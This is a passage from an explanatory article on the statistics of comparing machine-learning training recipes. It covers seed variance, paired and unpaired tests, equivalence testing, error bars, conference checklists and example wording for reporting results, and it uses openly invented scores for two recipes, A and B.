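| Simulated economy, with and without a basic income | 22 | 0.68 to 0.99 | Sharma |
| Grid-world agents, with and without memory | 30 | about 0 | Reveron-Fonseca |
| Small image classifier, two optimisers | 10 | −0.23 | Knopov and Shvai |
| Small image classifier, two activation functions | 10 | −0.44 | Knopov and Shvai |
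| BERT on SST-2, two fine-tuning learning rates | 25 | 0.48 | Knopov and Shvai |
| BERT on SST-2, MNLI and RTE, shorter and longer pretraining | 5 each | −0.43, −0.51, 0.80 | Knopov and Shvai |

The correlations from five or ten pairs are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Among the ordinary classifiers, only the 0.48 is clearly different from zero, and the models in each of those pairs started from the same pre-trained network, not just the same seed. In Sharma's economy, the learned policies seem to settle into a few distinct tax regimes. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines the regime, and that adding a basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. Image classifiers trained from scratch probably have no equivalent. In the AUROC example above, the two methods' scores for individual images correlated at 0.878 when they shared a seed and 0.876 when they didn't.

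With n seeds per model, pairing also reduces the t-test's degrees of freedom from about 2(n − 1) to n − 1. With three seeds, this raises the critical value from 2.78 to 4.30, so the correlation r between paired scores has to exceed about 0.58 before the smaller standard error makes up for it. With seven seeds, r has to exceed only about 0.21.

For A and B, trained from scratch for 100 epochs, the developer may as well use different seeds and Welch's test. Pairing makes more sense when both recipes fine-tune the same pre-trained network, but even then it isn't reliably useful. Kwok and colleagues found that the stability of pre-trained networks varies greatly between tasks, and that more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Anyone who shares seeds should use a paired test, because an unpaired test understates the noise if r is negative.

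### What to vary between runs

Repeated runs are less informative if they have too much in common. Bouthillier and colleagues express this in a formula for the variance of an average over k runs:

> variance of the average = v/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × v

Here v is the variance of a single score and ρ is the average correlation between runs, which comes from whatever the developer held fixed. The first term shrinks with more runs, but the second approaches ρ × v. If ρ is 0.1, averaging a thousand runs estimates the recipe's average no better than averaging ten independent ones.

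They measured the effect on five tasks with up to 100 runs. When they varied only the initial weights, as most researchers do, 100 runs were equivalent to at most about two fully independent ones. The equivalent number was between 2 and 10 when they varied only the data split, and between 2 and 100 when they varied everything except the choice of hyperparameters. Varying more takes no extra computing, because the number of runs is the same. Repeating the hyperparameter search for every run is better still, but 100 such runs took 1,070 hours instead of 21.

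This is compatible with the finding that one source of randomness produces nearly all the seed variance, because the two results concern different questions. Bouthillier and colleagues wanted the average over new splits of the data and new hyperparameter searches, so runs on the same split shared whatever error that split introduced. The developer of A and B is comparing fixed recipes on one validation set. For that comparison, varying the initial weights alone would probably do almost as well as varying every source of randomness in training, at least after long training. Varying the data order, augmentation and dropout as well requires nothing extra, though, so the developer should vary all four and record the seeds so that others can repeat each run.

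People most often leave pretraining out of their repeats. In Knopov and Shvai's BERT collection, two fine-tuning runs that started from the same pre-trained network had a correlation of 0.38 on two of the three tasks. By the formula above, five such runs are about as informative as two complete ones, and no number of them is as informative as three. The repeats have to include pretraining if the recipes differ in how they pretrain, but not if both recipes fine-tune one particular network.

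Someone who wants to claim that B would also win with other data has to vary the split, and then needs a different test. Random splits of one dataset overlap, so their results are correlated and an ordinary t-test understates the error. *Beyond Differences* uses

 a correction that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003. For J splits whose differences have a sample variance of s² and a correlation of ρ, it replaces s²/J with

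> s² × ( 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) )

With ten splits and a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the corrected standard error is 1.9 times the uncorrected one. *Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for estimating treatment effects, estimates ρ from how many examples the splits share. On synthetic data, where every seed draws a fresh sample, ρ is zero and no correction is needed.

### Spending a fixed budget

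If the developer has enough compute for 14 runs and plans to train each recipe 7 times, it makes sense to start with A. Five runs of A give a rough estimate of σ. If it is near 0.15 pp, the plan is sound. If it is near 0.30 pp, detecting a 0.25 pp gap would take 24 runs of each recipe, and the developer can stop before training B again. Stopping early for this reason doesn't produce false positives. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who tested changes before measuring seed noise, recommend measuring the noise first.

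The final comparison should still use equal numbers of runs of A and B. Thirteen runs of A and one of B give a standard error nearly twice that of seven and seven. But if several variants share A as their baseline, A should get more runs than each variant, because every comparison uses A's average. With m variants, the most efficient split gives A about √m times as many runs as each variant, so four variants with 5 runs each would need 10 runs of A.

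Labelling more validation images can cost less than training more runs. With 40,000 images, σ for a recipe like Jordan's 64-epoch one would be about 0.08 pp, and three runs per model, instead of seven, would be enough to detect a 0.25 pp gap. Labelling 30,000 more images would therefore save eight training runs across the two models. The extra images would save almost no runs for a recipe like Jordan's 4-epoch one, because nearly all of the variance there was underlying seed variance.

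Reveron-Fonseca shows how much the choice between more training runs, more evaluations and more test maps depends on what the developer measures. The agents acted partly at random, so even one trained agent scored differently each time. For the success rate at the end of training, extra evaluations helped little: detecting a 5-point gap took 43 pairs of runs with one evaluation each and 36 with three. They helped more for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, where evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance. Detecting a 10-point gap in that verdict took 93 pairs with one evaluation and 46 with three. For claims about new maps, the number of test maps was the main limit. Estimating the gap to within 5 points took 21 pairs for the fixed set of 64 maps but 178 for maps in general.

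Smaller proxy models need less compute per run, but their results often vary more between seeds. In the reinforcement-learning experiments on code described earlier, σ was roughly twice as large at 7 billion parameters as at 32 billion. Doubling σ quadruples the number of runs needed to detect the same gap, which can cancel most of the compute saved. An improvement in the proxy may also fail to carry over to the full-sized model. Proxies are therefore better for discarding weak ideas than for confirming a gain of a few tenths of a point.

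The developer should fix the number of runs before seeing any scores from the comparison. Training each recipe once more whenever the result is nearly significant, and stopping as soon as it is, raises the false-positive rate, because each new test is another occasion on which chance alone could produce a significant result. Even if σ is known exactly, comparing two equally good recipes after every new pair of runs gives a false-positive rate of 14% by the fifth pair and 19% by the tenth. A developer who wants the option of stopping early can plan five evenly spaced tests and require a difference of 2.41 standard errors at each instead of 1.96, which keeps the overall rate at 5%.

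## Reporting the result and acting on it

Suppose the developer trains each recipe seven more times with new seeds and scores every run at its final epoch on the same 10,000 validation images. These are invented scores, in per cent:

| Recipe | Accuracy of the seven runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval for the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 94.21, 94.38, 94.05, 94.30, 94.14, 94.45, 94.15 | 94.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 94.11 to 94.37 |
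| B | 94.52, 94.31, 94.60, 94.44, 94.70, 94.25, 94.40 | 94.46 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 94.31 to 94.61 |

The standard deviation shows how far a single run typically falls from the recipe's average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √7, and shows how precisely the seven runs estimate that average. The 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors in each direction. The developer could therefore correctly write B's result as 94.46 ± 0.16 (standard deviation), ± 0.06 (standard error) or ± 0.15 (95% interval), but ± 0.06 would make the result look far steadier than the other two would.

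Course notes from the University of Edinburgh warn that papers sometimes don't make clear what their error bars show. Readers can't tell from the length of a bar, because the 95% interval extends about one standard deviation from the mean with seven runs, 2.5 with three runs, and 0.4 with 25.

Most readers want to know how much the recipes differ, so the developer should give an interval for the difference. B's average accuracy is 0.22 pp higher, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.40 pp (Welch's t-test, p = 0.02). The interval shows that the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 40 images, which the p-value alone would not show.

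The reader also needs to know the number of runs, what varied between them, how the developer chose the epoch, and how many variants the developer tried before B. An error bar calculated from a single run's validation images should be labeled as covering item noise but not seed noise.

### Why overlapping error bars are a poor test

The difference is significant even though the two 95% intervals in the table overlap between 94.31 and 94.37. When two averages have equal standard errors, the standard error of their difference is only 1.41 times as large as either one, because the two errors partly cancel. Requiring the intervals not to overlap adds the two margins of error together, as if both averages were always wrong in the least favourable direction.

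With many runs, two 95% intervals just touch when the gap is 2 × 1.96 / 1.41 = 2.77 standard errors of the difference (p ≈ 0.006). Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, gives the same figure. Bars that show one standard error mislead in the opposite direction. They just touch when the gap is 1.41 standard errors of the difference (p ≈ 0.16), so even a clear space between them can be weak evidence that the models differ.

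Arawjo finds that when AI companies plot error bars at all, they mostly show one standard error, often without a label. He recommends labelled 95% intervals, which are better for a single average but can't replace an interval for the difference between two averages. With only seven runs per recipe, the developer can also plot all fourteen scores, which would reveal a failed run that an error bar would hide.

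### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

In the earlier example with three runs of each recipe, the gap was 0.25 pp and the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to +0.59 pp. The gap is not significant, but the interval is compatible with B being better by more than half a point. Reporting that A and B "perform equally well" would treat a lack of data as evidence that they are equal.

Knopov and Shvai recommend the two one-sided tests procedure for anyone who wants to claim equality. Before the experiment, the developer fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. One test has to reject the possibility that B is worse by δ or more, and the other the possibility that B is better by δ or more:

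> (gap + δ) / SE > t and (gap − δ) / SE < −t

Here SE is the standard error of the gap between the averages, and t is the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. The two tests need no multiple-comparison correction because the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

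For the seven runs of A and B, the 90% interval is 0.08 to 0.36 pp. With a margin of 0.5 pp, the recipes count as equivalent, even though B is significantly better. These findings are compatible because B is probably better, but by too little to matter to someone who chose that margin. With a margin of 0.25 pp, the developer couldn't claim equivalence.

Knopov and Shvai found the same combination in real data when they compared two learning rates for fine-tuning 25 copies of BERT. On MNLI the difference was 0.40 points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52, so it was clearly above zero and well within a margin of 1 point. On SST-2 the interval ran from 0.67 to 1.01, which exceeded the 1-point margin by 0.01 points, so someone choosing the margin after seeing the result might be tempted to set it at 1.1.

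#### Two runs when the test needed twelve

Their main case is the pair of image-model training methods described earlier, with two runs each and average AUROC scores 0.0056 apart. One method was more complicated to implement, and they judged that a gain below 0.01 wouldn't justify the extra work, so they used 0.01 as the margin. They chose this margin while analysing the results, and acknowledge that a new experiment should fix it beforehand. The 90% interval was almost four times as wide as the range it had to fit inside, so the test could not show that the methods were equivalent.

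With two runs per method, failing to establish equivalence was close to inevitable. In a simulation with the same amount of noise, two runs per method established equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical. Raising that to 80% would have required twelve runs per method. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, twelve runs per method would establish equivalence only 36% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 42.

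The number of runs needed depends heavily on the margin. For identical methods, a margin of 0.02 would need about five runs each and a margin of 0.005 would need 45. All these counts are rough, because the noise estimate comes from only four runs. Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five runs per method whatever the formula gives, and checking for failed runs first, because a recipe that occasionally collapses could otherwise pass as equivalent to a reliable one.

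Claiming that two recipes are equal therefore takes at least as much evidence as claiming that they differ. If A and B came from identical recipes, showing that the recipes differ by less than 0.25 pp would take about as many runs as detecting a true difference of 0.25 pp.

### The probability of winning a single comparison

Bouthillier and colleagues propose reporting how often one recipe would beat the other if each were trained once. The developer can estimate this for A and B by comparing every run of B with every run of A. B scores higher in 42 of the 49 comparisons, or 86%.

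They then use a bootstrap interval for this probability to choose among three verdicts. If the lower limit is 50% or less, the result could be noise and supports no conclusion. If the upper limit is 75% or less, any improvement is too small to be meaningful. Otherwise, the recipe counts as better. The interval for B runs from roughly 60% to 100%, so B counts as better, although seven runs are far fewer than the 29 they recommend.

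In their simulations, this rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, compared with 10% and 75% for single runs. Part of the gain comes from using more data, since the rule used 50 runs per algorithm. But averaging 50 runs and requiring a lead of typical published size missed about 90% of meaningful improvements, which is worse than single runs. That fixed threshold was two standard deviations of a single score, and an algorithm with a true lead that large would win 92% of single comparisons. Most meaningful improvements were smaller than the threshold, so measuring them more accurately by averaging made them less likely to pass it.

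A team that will train the recipe once can read an 86% probability of winning as its chance of getting a better score from B than from A. The team can't calculate that chance from a 0.22 pp difference in averages unless it also knows σ.

The share of comparisons that B wins is a poor replacement for the difference in accuracy, because it also depends on the size of the validation set. Suppose B is truly better by 0.1 pp. With 10,000 images and a σ of 0.15 pp, B would win 68% of comparisons. With 40,000 images, σ for a recipe like Jordan's would fall to about 0.08 pp, and B would win about 81%, crossing the 75% threshold although neither recipe had changed. B can also win nearly every comparison with a tiny gain if there is almost no noise, so the developer should report both the win rate and the difference.

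Passing the test also doesn't show that B wins at least 75% of the time. The 75% condition applies only to the upper limit of the interval, which is nearly always above 75% when there are few runs.

### Choosing a model and claiming an improvement

If A and B cost the same to train and run, the developer can choose the one that scored higher without first showing that it is better. Suppose the only evidence is the corrected single-run gap of 0.25 pp, σ is 0.15 pp, and real differences between such recipes have a standard deviation of 0.3 pp. Then the chance that B is the worse recipe is about 17%. But if B is worse, it is probably only slightly worse, so the expected loss from choosing it is about 0.016 pp, or less than two images in 10,000. Fourteen more training runs to avoid that loss would rarely be worth the money.

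Training each variant only once can even be the better way to search. Suppose a developer has compute for 12 runs, real differences between variants have a standard deviation of 0.1 pp, and the seed-to-seed standard deviation σ is 0.15 pp. Training 12 variants once each and keeping the top scorer gives an expected true gain of 0.09 pp over the average variant, though the winning score is less trustworthy. Training four variants three times each and keeping the one with the highest mean score gives 0.08 pp. If σ were 0.3 pp, the two gains would be about equal.

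Evidence of a real difference matters more when one model costs more than the other. The developer should then compare the interval for the accuracy difference with the smallest gain that would justify the extra cost.

A claim that recipe B improves accuracy needs stronger evidence because other people will act on it. They may add B's extra complexity to their code or use B as the baseline for the next small improvement. They also see only the comparisons that someone thought worth publishing. If each published claim had an 83% chance of being right, many published recipes would not improve accuracy.

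Bouthillier and colleagues recommend that a published table highlight the best method and every method that the evidence can't separate from it. They consider the choice of a winner partly arbitrary in contests with hundreds of entrants, since another test set might have changed the order.

### When training is too expensive to repeat

A limited compute budget can be a good reason to run each experiment once. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single-run losses because repeating full pretraining is often too expensive. Its experiments check whether the same trends appear with different numbers of machines, ways of connecting them and model sizes, rather than with different seeds. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains research agents, also cites its compute budget as the reason for not repeating full runs.

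When runs are expensive, comparing A and B in new settings, such as different model sizes, can be more useful than repeating the same comparison. If the two recipes were equally good, one of them would win all six of six separately trained comparisons only 3% of the time. Six wins for B would also show that its advantage isn't limited to one model size. This approach requires a new run of both recipes in every setting and a report of every setting tried. It supports the claim that B generally helps, but each individual gap remains as uncertain as before.

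The cost of training can explain why researchers didn't repeat a comparison, but the evidence from repeated runs is still missing. Large models haven't reliably shown less seed variance than small ones, and a mistaken conclusion about pretraining is expensive for everyone who adopts it. Researchers who can't repeat the full comparison may still be able to repeat the baseline at a smaller scale, which at least shows whether training is stable. If they can't afford that either, they can state that each number comes from one run, as *Bidirectional Representations Augmented Autoregressive Biological Sequence Generation* (2025) does.

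### What conferences and contests require

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submission. Under its error-bar guidelines, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), researchers should state what the error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. One-sigma bars are acceptable if labelled. These guidelines don't cover how researchers choose the epoch, so researchers can follow them and still report inflated scores.

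Researchers may answer "no" on the checklist if they justify it, and a copy of the instructions in *Paper information checklist* lists computational expense as an acceptable reason. The checklist therefore makes single runs visible without banning them. Its answers can still leave important details unclear. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) explains that it has no error bars but reports both the average and the best results over three seeds. The difference between average and best matters when gaps are small. If σ is 0.15 pp, the best of three runs is on average 0.13 pp above the recipe's mean.

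Other conferences ask similar questions. In its *Reproducibility Checklist* for 2023, AAAI asks for the number of runs behind each result, a measure of variation and a statistical test of any improvement. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, asks whether a reported number is a maximum, a mean or a single run. It based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two others. Despite such questions, statistical testing isn't routine. By Arawjo's account, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test.

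Benjamin Recht, who worked on the new ImageNet test set described earlier, thinks NeurIPS's rules on error bars have gone too far. In *Standard error of what now* (2025), he describes how the conference expanded a single question in 2021 into a long paragraph by 2024. He considers the original question reasonable because it is useful to know whether a result is stable. But he argues that nobody has shown that the longer rules improve papers, and that the major advances of the past 15 years came from intuition. He also objects that the conference demands details about normal approximations while letting researchers withhold their code. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), the only mandate he supports is a stronger norm of openness in code, data and models.

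Recht's argument is convincing for large improvements, which don't need a t-test, but weaker for a gap of 0.4 pp, which nobody can judge from the two scores alone. Open code would help with small gaps too, since others could rerun both recipes with new seeds, but someone still has to pay for those runs and decide how many are enough.

Some public contests are stricter than the conferences. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the least time. The rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets this target. Prime Intellect, an AI company that has let agents compete in the speedrun, describes a similar requirement on the optimiser track as a way to prevent "seed hacking".

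In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest for very small language models, a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats at p < 0.01. Runpod, which supplied computing for the contest, says in *OpenAI's Parameter Golf* that three runs were typically enough. With a t-test, three runs can reach p < 0.01 only if their average improvement exceeds 0.005 nats by about four times their standard deviation, so the noise must have been very small compared with the gains.

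These contests have an easier statistical problem than the developer of A and B, because they compare runs with a fixed target that has no noise. But a significance level alone doesn't prevent a lucky pass after many attempts. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the company dealt with this by reproducing every record submission itself. That was sensible, because coding agents had made experiments much easier to run.

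The rules for reruns should also be fixed in advance. In a small fine-tuning contest on Hugging Face, the organisers rerun each record-setting entry three times with new seeds. A commenter pointed out that a batch with a stalled run gets a fourth run, so the number of runs depends on the outcome, and the choice of when to stop can reintroduce selection bias.

### Wording for A and B

With one run each and no saved predictions, the developer can report the scores but can't say which recipe is better:

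> We trained each model once and did not measure seed variance. B scored 94.8% and A 94.4% on the same 10,000 validation images, each at its best epoch out of 100. The gap would be significant only if the seed standard deviation were below 0.14 pp, and a similar published recipe had one of 0.15 pp. We are continuing with B because it needs no more compute than A, but we do not claim that its recipe is better.

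If the developer tried other variants before B, the number of variants tried belongs in the first sentence of the reported result. "B outperforms A" would be true of these two scores, but most readers would take it as a claim about the training recipes.

Per-image predictions allow an interval for the gap, from the same calculation as McNemar's test:

> We trained each model once and kept the epoch, out of 100, with the highest validation accuracy. B was right on 250 images that A got wrong, and A was right on 210 that B got wrong. The gap is 0.40 percentage points (95% interval −0.02 to +0.82; McNemar's test, p = 0.06). The interval includes seed noise only if errors on different images are independent, and it does not correct for the choice of epoch. The result favours B but does not establish an improvement.

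Seven new runs of each recipe support a claim about the recipes themselves:

> We trained each recipe seven times, a number we fixed in advance, with a new random seed for the initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout in each run. We left out the runs that first suggested B was better. At the final epoch, mean validation accuracy was 94.46% for B (standard deviation 0.16 percentage points) and 94.24% for A (0.14 percentage points). B's recipe was better by 0.22 percentage points on this validation set (95% interval 0.04 to 0.40; Welch's t-test, p = 0.02). We have not compared the recipes on other data.
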